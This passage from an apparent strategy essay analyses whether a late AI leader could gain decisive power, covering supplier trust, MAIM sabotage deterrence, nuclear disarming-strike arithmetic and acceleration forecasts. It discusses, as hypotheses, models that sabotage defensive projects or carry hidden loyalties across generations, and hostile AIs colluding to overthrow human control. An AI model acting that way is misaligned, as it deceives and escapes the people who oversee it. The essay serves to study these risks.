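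Demski's objection is weaker in the late-leader scenario than in "AI 2027", where a few allied AIs do most of the work within a couple of years. In a ten-year gradual phase, many companies' models would build the defences, and their developers would have replaced most of those models long before the leader acted. A model that sabotaged a project in the third year would have to guess which defences a much later system would need to get past. The objection is strong again for anything people build or update after the acceleration begins, and for defences built by a supplier whose models pass a secret loyalty from one generation to the next.

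Kokotajlo is more convincing about the company that makes the AI than about its customers. Leaders in a race have strong incentives to believe that their own system is safe. A foreign government or rival firm may distrust the supplier from the start, and it can hire experts or buy a second opinion without first persuading the supplier's staff. It cannot retrain the model, but it can stop using it for work it cannot check.

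### Other suppliers, open weights and local models

A buyer loses little capability by using several suppliers while the best companies' models are similarly capable, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were on cyber skills in April 2026. It mostly takes extra money and the work of keeping a second system ready. Cursor's users could already choose among different companies' models, and Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) quotes the renamed tool's commitment to "a variety of third-party models".

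Several suppliers in one country are still subject to one government. The June order covered a single company, but the same letter to three companies would have left foreign defenders without any of the newest American models. Using suppliers in different countries reduces this risk but can mean relying on weaker models. China's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on the hardest tasks that summer. Leaders may also distrust foreign models. Kokotajlo wrote that American leaders would not, and should not, trust an adviser built by the Chinese company in his scenario.

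A company that makes its AI trustworthy may also fall behind in capability. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the acceleration and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months.

Hostile AIs from different suppliers might also cooperate. Finnveden expected them to find ways to communicate, overthrow human control and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could inform on the others for a reward. He thought humans might be better placed than the AIs to make deals, since humans can use courts and contracts, while an AI that plans to break the law gives its partners little reason to trust its promises. Finnveden put the chance that humans would offer a large enough reward at under a half,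 even if such an offer would work. He also doubted that people could judge accusations between AIs far more intelligent than themselves. Accusations are much easier to judge with the AI of the gradual phase, so different suppliers' models are more useful as checks on one another before the acceleration than during it.

Once a defender has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. However, these models lag several months behind the frontier, which matters little for simple flaws but a great deal for difficult ones. If the publisher stops releasing new versions, the defender's copy falls further behind. Any laboratory can examine an open-weight model for as long as it likes, but researchers have no reliable way to detect a well-hidden loyalty in its parameters. Eli Lifland, another participant in the 2025 discussion, thought that learning to evaluate an AI's loyalty might matter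 more than learning to build a loyal AI. A long gradual phase would give people more time to learn.

Running a model on one's own machines also keeps the work private. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. A future leader that kept similar records of defensive work would hold details of its customers' code and of flaws they had not yet fixed. A local model avoids this exposure, and the supplier cannot change it without notice. But unless a developer agrees to install a closed model on the defender's machines, the defender is limited to open-weight models, and often to small ones. The best open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so the personal adviser that Buterin wants on everyone's own device would be weaker still.

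A hospital group or ministry could rent the strongest model to search its software for flaws, because the repairs would outlast the contract, and keep a weaker local model for monitoring, which has to continue if the supplier turns hostile. The supplier would still see its code, and a late leader could search that code again with a better model.

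## Rival states: detection, sabotage and nuclear retaliation

A hospital that distrusts its AI supplier can look for another one, but a rival state can also spy on the supplier, steal its models, damage its data centres and threaten it with nuclear weapons. It can do these things with weaker AI than the leader has, so a state that used the gradual phase to prepare might still be able to hold the leader back after a late acceleration.

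### What a rival can prepare

Governments already watch one another's AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks the United States has followed China's progress closely since about 2015, and assumes China does the same. He expects China to have the easier job because security at American AI companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that has few limits on watching its own people for spies. However, many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can examine them directly.

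A decade of steadily improving AI would help both countries' agencies sort through what they collect. It would also give them time to recruit people inside the laboratories, find ways into the networks, and learn which power lines and suppliers each data centre depends on.

A rival might also steal the leader's models. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, consider it very likely that China could steal a leading American model if it wanted one, since a model is a set of files. Theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on. The stolen copy would also soon be out of date during an acceleration.

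The United States, China and Russia are modernising their nuclear arsenals and bringing AI into their militaries, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. A government that expects to fall behind in AI can build extra missile launchers, decoys and protected communication links years in advance.

### A threat to sabotage any bid for dominance

The best-known proposal for turning these abilities into a deterrent is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, that the other great powers know this, and that rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that might give a rival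 such a monopoly, and they think governments that expect sabotage will hold back from starting one. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

A state would start with spying and hidden interference, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. The proposal also recommends that governments discuss which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and let rivals verify what they are doing. It is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers, which is roughly the same as the late acceleration.

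Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage weapons projects they fear, but not that sabotage reliably works, since North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

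### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, rejecting the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI development becomes intolerable. Finally, they argued that each country would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a conflict. They called this a possible "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

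They also doubted that a determined government would give in. If it stops its own project, it loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack anyway, and agreed steps and inspections would make that less chaotic. They also argued that leading AI projects are easy to damage, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a leader that went ahead despite the threat would have to spend money and time on protection.

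The case that sabotage would slow a leader is stronger than the case that it would stop one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, explains why. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice a spoiled run and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample. If sabotage wiped out one month's progress in every three, twelve months of work would take eighteen.

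Delaney estimated how likely a large delay is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay the American effort by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is the chance that the United States is delayed and also backs down. By his definitions, the chance of a delay of at least six months is the product of the first two, or 42%. All three inputs are guesses, but the distinction matters because a leader that loses six months and keeps going may still win.

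Nuclear weapons also protect the leader. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

Hardening makes sabotage more difficult. If the gradual phase produces better software, the leader's data centres will run it too, so the improvements that protect rivals from a late leader's cyberattack would also protect the leader from theirs. After the acceleration, the leader would also have much better AI to guard its networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja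 would avoid this by having states refrain from some protective measures. Mazarr instead wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could knock it out. A leader considering decisive action would surely prefer Mazarr's advice, at least for its own facilities.

### Whether a rival would notice in time

A rival cannot sabotage an acceleration it has not noticed. Satellites can find new data centres, and customs records may show where chips go. But Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and these are much harder to observe. The release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that cost far less than its American counterparts, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A rival can also think it sees an acceleration when there is none. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced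 chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly.

Satellites might not detect a late acceleration, because the company could move its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers without putting up another building. Outsiders might learn of it from an informer, from stolen messages, or from odd signs such as a company that stopped releasing its best models while its electricity use stayed the same. They might also learn of it from the news, since company leaders have talked openly about using AI to speed up research, though a leader planning decisive action would presumably talk less.

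The switch also does not happen all at once. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had fully automated its research. MIRI describes how a leader could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact limit. No country has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what it would do in response. That argument works for a single shocking act, but it is less convincing for a change that may have gone on for years before the rival's government decides that it is too much.

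Estimates of the time available for sabotage differ. David Abecassis thought superintelligence could follow the start of automated research within days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put the gap at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He thinks a faster one might take China by surprise, and in a slower one the leader might never get far enough ahead to matter. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can reach superintelligence, so they might misread good intelligence reports.

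Suppose a rival needs three months to become confident that the acceleration has started, two months to agree on a response, and one month to see whether covert sabotage has worked. If the acceleration takes a year, the rival has six months left for stronger measures. If it takes four months, the leader finishes before the rival has agreed on a response. Years of preparation could shorten each of these stages, because a government that already has people inside the laboratory and a plan prepared needs less time to investigate and debate. Starting early also matters because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack, so a threat that takes too long to carry out would not deter it.

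Sabotage therefore looks like a possible way to slow a leader whose acceleration takes a year or more, but a poor way to slow a much faster one. Even when it works, it delays the leader's programme by months and does not end it.

### Finding every submarine and launcher

Nuclear retaliation depends on the rival's weapons surviving a first attack, not on the rival noticing the acceleration in time. Horowitz (2026) looks at many ways AI might affect nuclear stability and concludes that the effect will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities.

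In their *Foreign Affairs* article *The end of mutual assured destruction?* (2025), Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether AI could remove those capabilities. They discussed the question that November with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, where Winter-Levy explained why it matters. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet there are limits to what the United States can make Russia do. When a nuclear-armed government cares enough about something such as its territory or survival, it can raise the risk of nuclear war until the other side stops pushing. A leader in AI would meet the same limits unless it could take the rival's weapons away.

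A state leading in AI could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left.

Submarines are the hardest to destroy. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean for months at a time, under water that blocks radar. Sound travels through water, but engineers design submarines to be quiet, and growing shipping traffic makes the sea around them louder. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean" where they could no longer hide. Winter-Levy thought AI would most likely achieve this by combining data from thousands of sensors, underwater drones, intercepted signals and spies. He also thought AI might come up with a method nobody has imagined.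 But he called the physics brutal, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single vessel could be enough to make the attack fail.

Road-mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry and fire missiles, look more vulnerable. Crews hide them under netting, in tunnels and under bridges, and move them in short trips at night or under cloud. AI is already good at finding objects in large sets of images, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, where anyone could photograph them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to shrink the area an attacker would need to search.

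Defenders have cheap countermeasures, including decoy trucks, netting over roads and faster launchers. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can get up to 20 kilometres from where the attacker last saw it, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed to 80 kilometres an hour quadruples that area to about 5,000 square kilometres. The launcher has to be able to leave the road to use all of it, and an attacker that could watch the launcher continuously and steer its missiles in flight would cancel the gain. None of these countermeasures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Many would also still work years later, which makes them a useful form of hardening.

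### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the leader's attack destroys each one with probability 0.95. On average, 15 survive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95^300, or about 2 in 10 million. The leader would need a success rate of about 99.8% against each warhead to have an even chance of destroying them all.

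| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 2 in 10 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.77% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Missile defence helps the leader less than it might seem. If the strike destroys 95% of the warheads and the defences stop 80% of the rest, each warhead has a 1% chance of getting through. As in the 99% row, three warheads land on average, and there is a 5% chance that none does.

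But the warheads' fates are not independent, because one missile carries several warheads and one submarine carries many missiles. If the 300 warheads are on 60 launchers with five each, and the leader destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, the chance that none survives rises to about 5%. If they are on twelve submarines with 25 each, the chance is 54%. In every case, 15 warheads survive on average. The rival's protection against losing them all depends on the number of separate targets the leader has to destroy, so doubling its warheads without adding launchers would not increase that protection.

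The command system is the extreme case, because all 300 warheads may depend on it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but the digital links between a state's leaders and its weapons are easier to reach. If the AI leader has a 50% chance of disabling every link, it has at least a 50% chance that nobody fires back, even if its missiles and aircraft would have left 15 warheads intact. Destroying the warheads one at a time would give the same odds only with the 99.77% success rate against each one.

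A rival can make this kind of shared failure less likely. Delaney notes that it can keep command systems off outside networks. It can also let commanders act if they lose contact. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister for the captain to open if the government no longer exists. An officer who can fire without new orders might do so by mistake, but such arrangements are much harder for even a very capable AI to defeat, because they need no signal that it could block.

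Parts of the leader's plan can also fail together. A figure of 95% might come from simulations that assume the tracking software is right. If the software has one serious error, or if the rival has fooled it with decoys, nearly all the warheads might survive. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that nobody can test a full first strike, or a cyberattack on the real command network, before relying on it. A president told that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to launch hundreds or thousands of weapons without being able to check the claim. More intelligence doesn't remove this doubt, because much of the doubt is about what the other side has hidden.

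Researchers disagree about how much AI will change nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could revive the disarming strike that military planners have long considered. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a lot of hype in claims about AI and deterrence and gives the MAIM proposal as an example.

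Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If a late leader gains an advantage before its rival adapts, the rival's forces may be vulnerable for a time. New missile defences or a network of underwater sensors would take years to build, and the rival would see them going up. But the leader could also run better AI on data it already collects, and the rival might never learn that its submarines had become easier to find. This case is the most worrying for the hardening argument, because the rival would have no particular reason to act. Its best protection would be spare launchers, decoys and independent orders put in place during the gradual phase, without knowing exactly what they were for.

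Even then, the leader would have to bring the new technique into its armed forces, which means testing it, writing new procedures and rehearsing thousands of steps. Winter-Levy expects this work to slow states down even if the technology changes overnight. It would probably slow a private company, which has no nuclear forces, even more.

### Why a rival might strike first

The fear of losing a deterrent can cause a war by itself. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a RAND working group's concern that better analysis of sensor data could convince governments that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, whether or not they were, and lead them to take drastic steps. A government in that position might disperse its weapons, put them on higher alert or give more officers the authority to fire. All of these would make a disarming strike harder but an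 accidental war more likely.

A rival that sees the leader accelerate may also attack the AI project while it still can. Whether this looks sensible depends on four quantities: the chance d that the leader will dominate if nobody interferes, the fraction r by which an attack would reduce that chance, the chance w that the attack starts a major war, and how many times worse a war would be than domination, W. The attack looks worthwhile if

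d × r > w × W

Suppose an attack would halve the leader's chance of domination, and the rival considers war twice as bad as being dominated. If the rival put the chance of domination at 4% in the gradual phase, it would attack only if the risk of war were below 1%. If news of an acceleration raised its estimate to 60%, it would attack at any risk below 15%. The numbers are invented, and no government would decide this way, but a rival's willingness to risk war could rise within weeks, with no new hostility on either side.

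Arnold describes how fear can then escalate. Each side knows the other might attack if it believed a breakthrough was near, so each has a reason to attack first. States with little AI of their own may be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Kokotajlo ranked a third world war behind only loss of control and concentration of power among the problems of building superintelligence. He asked what China and Russia would think of an American AI that was improving itself, since they might expect it to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders.

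A rival that trusts its own defences has less reason to attack. If the rival in the example believed that enough of its submarines would survive to keep the chance of domination at 10% even after the acceleration, it would attack only if the risk of war were below 2.5%. Hardening the rival's defences would then protect the leader from a panicked first strike, as well as protecting the rival.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM rests on this reasoning. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and AI infrastructure tough enough that neither could expect to get away with a sudden attack. He wants to preserve an ability to retaliate by many means, as secure nuclear forces did during the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing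 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing counters to rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr is confident partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps over a long time, with no single moment that offers anyone complete dominance. He accepts that this would change if one profound threshold forced a country to face the possibility of strategic defeat, and a late acceleration could be such a threshold. His resilience measures would still help, but countries would be under the most pressure to break their promises not to attack when those promises mattered most.

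## How a late acceleration changes the size of the lead

How much a late acceleration adds to the lead depends largely on whether rivals can use the new progress too. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could pull far ahead even if AI progress were gradual, but then found a serious mistake in his argument.

### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this forecast in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

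Kokotajlo drew his evidence from the history of war and borrowed the Elo rating scale from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by about 1860. He admitted that he was no historian. No state ever had a 30-year lead, because the great powers stayed close behind one another. But if a 30-year lead would have been enough at the old pace, a lead of three years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and about four months at 100 times.

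Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project could get far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project publishes some of its discoveries and keeps others secret, and it can use everything public as well as its own secrets. The project with the most secrets then has the most to work with, even though all the others together discover more.

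This depends on the leader's discoveries staying secret. Kokotajlo noted that England had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does, and that spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also expected AI companies to survive for years on investors' money, so they would not have to sell their best work. The weaker projects might pool their discoveries, but he thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

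In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. The first is a year ahead of the second, but spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months by the midpoint. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed earlier, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. He thought a 30-year lead decisive, and six months would equal that only if progress were at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, which is towards the top of that earlier range.

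### Distance and time on the motorway

Kokotajlo's more serious mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in about January 2021. In his model the leader's stock of secrets grew, but his conclusion depended on the leader staying months or years ahead.

He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, when projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the lead in capability widens while the lead in time stays fixed.

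Most projects also use other people's discoveries. Kokotajlo supposed that 90% of the leader's progress came from public work, which speeds up both the leader and the follower. The leader still gets slightly further ahead in progress, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

Suppose the leader is 100 discoveries ahead and its rival gains 100 a year, so the lead is one year. Then progress becomes ten times faster. Over the next year the leader gains 900 public discoveries and 100 of its own, while the rival gains the same 900 and 90 of its own. The leader is now 110 discoveries ahead, but the rival is gaining 990 a year and would need about six weeks to reach the leader's present position.

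Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. When progress is widely distributed, fast progress by itself makes a decisive advantage less likely.

How far widely spread AI protects the world from a late leader depends on whether the leader's advances keep reaching its followers. In the gradual phase they spread easily, because companies sell their models, publish papers and release parameters. In a late acceleration, the leader's AI does much of the research on the leader's own computers, and the results can stay there. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an acceleration that comes from better software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that involves the whole chain of chip technology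 and production to spread power across many countries and industries. A chip manufacturer usually sells to several AI companies, so its improvements help the followers as well as the leader.

Even after his correction, Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage was possible if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a company might win without fighting a state, by gaining control of its government through lobbying, activism and underhand methods.

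One commenter asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model had been "a bit janky". If the commenter was right, part of the original argument survives, because a rival that stays the same amount of time behind falls further behind in ideas when progress speeds up.

### Turning months into a ratio

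Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 how the gap could open. If every AI improves exponentially, he said, the ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a project that is slightly ahead increases its ratio over the others. The worst case is a single leap, such as an algorithm that makes everyone's computing power much more effective. Whoever finds it first can use it to look for the next improvements before anyone else has it.

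When the leader and its rivals follow the same path of steady doublings, a short formula converts a lead in time into a lead in capability:

capability ratio = 2^(lead in time / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is four months ahead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If progress becomes five times faster, capability doubles every 0.8 months. The same four-month lead now contains five doublings, so the leader is 32 times as capable as its rival.

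The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's takes time to reach 32. When the leader accelerates, its rival is four months away from accelerating. Until then, the leader doubles its capability every 0.8 months and the rival doubles its own every four months, so the ratio doubles once a month.

| Months since the leader accelerated | Ratio of leader to rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 |
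| 3 | 16 |
| 4 and later | 32 |

After four months the rival accelerates too, if it can, and the ratio stops rising.

Suppose that decisive action requires a ratio of 10. The leader reaches it after about 2.3 months. If the gradual years have hardened the world enough to raise the requirement to 40, the leader never reaches it and the window never opens. But a lead of about 4.3 months, barely a week longer than the leader's actual lead, would have produced a ratio of 40.

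Raising the bar from 10 to 40 means the leader needs two more doublings, which take eight months at the old speed and 1.6 months at the new one. If the defences stay as they were when the acceleration began, the leader can offset the rise by working for another 1.6 months. If the defenders' AI keeps improving at the leader's pace, waiting doesn't help, and the leader needs to have started 1.6 months further ahead.

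The result is very sensitive to both the lead and the speed-up, as these ratios show.

| Lead in time | No acceleration | 3 times faster | 5 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 23 | 181 | 32,768 |

For a leader four months ahead, raising the bar from 10 to 40 makes a difference only if progress becomes between about 3.3 and 5.3 times faster. With a smaller speed-up the leader would not reach even 10, and with a larger one it would pass 40 anyway. The higher bar would give defenders no extra time against Buterin's single leap, because an improvement that made the leader 100 times more capable overnight would clear both bars on the same day.

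### No agreed scale

The bars of 10 and 40 are invented, and there is no agreed scale of capability for measuring the real ones. One existing scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Four months' progress is therefore a little under 5 points, or about 23 if progress were five times faster.

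*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same index but treats each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7. On that scale, a four-month lead is a ratio of about 100 even without acceleration. Another common measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own. This doubles every four months according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, so the same lead is a ratio of 2. All these numbers describe the same lead, and none of them measures how much better an attacker has to be to disable a rival's data centres.

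Comparisons are easier in units of time. Hardening that would take the leader eight months to overcome at its old speed would take 1.6 months at five times that speed, whichever scale is used to measure progress. If defenders added the same amount of protection each month, they would fall behind, because the leader would overcome each month's addition in about six days.

That is true only where more capability helps the attacker. Once defenders have closed every flaw in a program, even an AI that is 32 times better at finding flaws will find none. An attacker that needs thousands of drones still has to build them, even if its designs are very good.

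### What a six-month lag would mean

In the 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson thought defenders could tolerate being six months behind because building is slow. If both sides need 24 months to build what they have designed, a defender that starts six months late will have finished three-quarters of its defences when the attacker is ready. If AI-run factories cut the building time to six months, the defender will have only just started.

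Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare carefully and quickly enough to foil any particular method of attack, such as a biological weapon. But he had doubts about methods the defenders had not thought of.

Davidson asked how much either side could build in six months, while Kokotajlo also considered how much more the leader would know by then. If research runs ten times faster, a defender six months behind is missing what used to be five years of discoveries. Even with plenty of time to build defences, it may not have thought of the one it needs.

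Finnveden suggested using several companies' AI systems to run different units within one country's armed forces, so that no single system controlled them all. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could organise its arms production to survive one supplier's AI turning hostile. He doubted that it would, because doing so would slow the country in its race with China and leaders who already trusted the AI would see no need for it.

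Davidson's argument is stronger if the acceleration comes late. In "AI 2027" the defenders start from almost nothing, whereas after ten gradual years they may already have installed their air filters, decoys and spare launchers. But the time it takes to build things protects them only against attackers that have to build something, and a leader can break into its rivals' networks or persuade their officials using computers it already has.

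### Whether AI research is accelerating

The best-known estimate of how sharp a late acceleration could be comes from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimate that, once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. They give about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period. Growth in computing power would add to this progress.

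In the ratio table, a four-month lead gives a ratio of 8 at three times the speed and about 1,000 at ten times the speed. A fourfold rise in the bar would therefore stop the leader in part of the range between those speeds, but would do very little against a tenfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. In reply to criticism, Davidson conceded that the model allowed for too little uncertainty about how far software could improve, and so gave too little weight to the most dramatic outcomes.

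To illustrate the higher figures, they cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A millionfold improvement in software might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times faster than a human, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times faster.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether a self-sustaining acceleration had started, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Automating all research does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

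The test tracks the effect of a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A better model makes research more productive, more research produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce a better model. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, and a 15% improvement in efficiency raises the index by roughly one point. So if a one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive, it leads to at least one more point, and the process can sustain itself. Below 15%, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration fades.

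Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little measurable help. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, a compound gain of 9% a point. The researchers think the engineers were very likely overestimating, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is also an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The researchers believe the figure is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

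The companies' own figures, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, also rose quickly. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures how much faster the next model arrives. Code is only one part of research, and a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

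Forecasts vary just as widely. In August 2025, METR reported that experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20%, while people with a strong forecasting record put it at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

### What could cut an acceleration short

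An acceleration may also stop early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that need equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited burst of progress a "growth spurt", and they think this kind of uneven progress is very likely.

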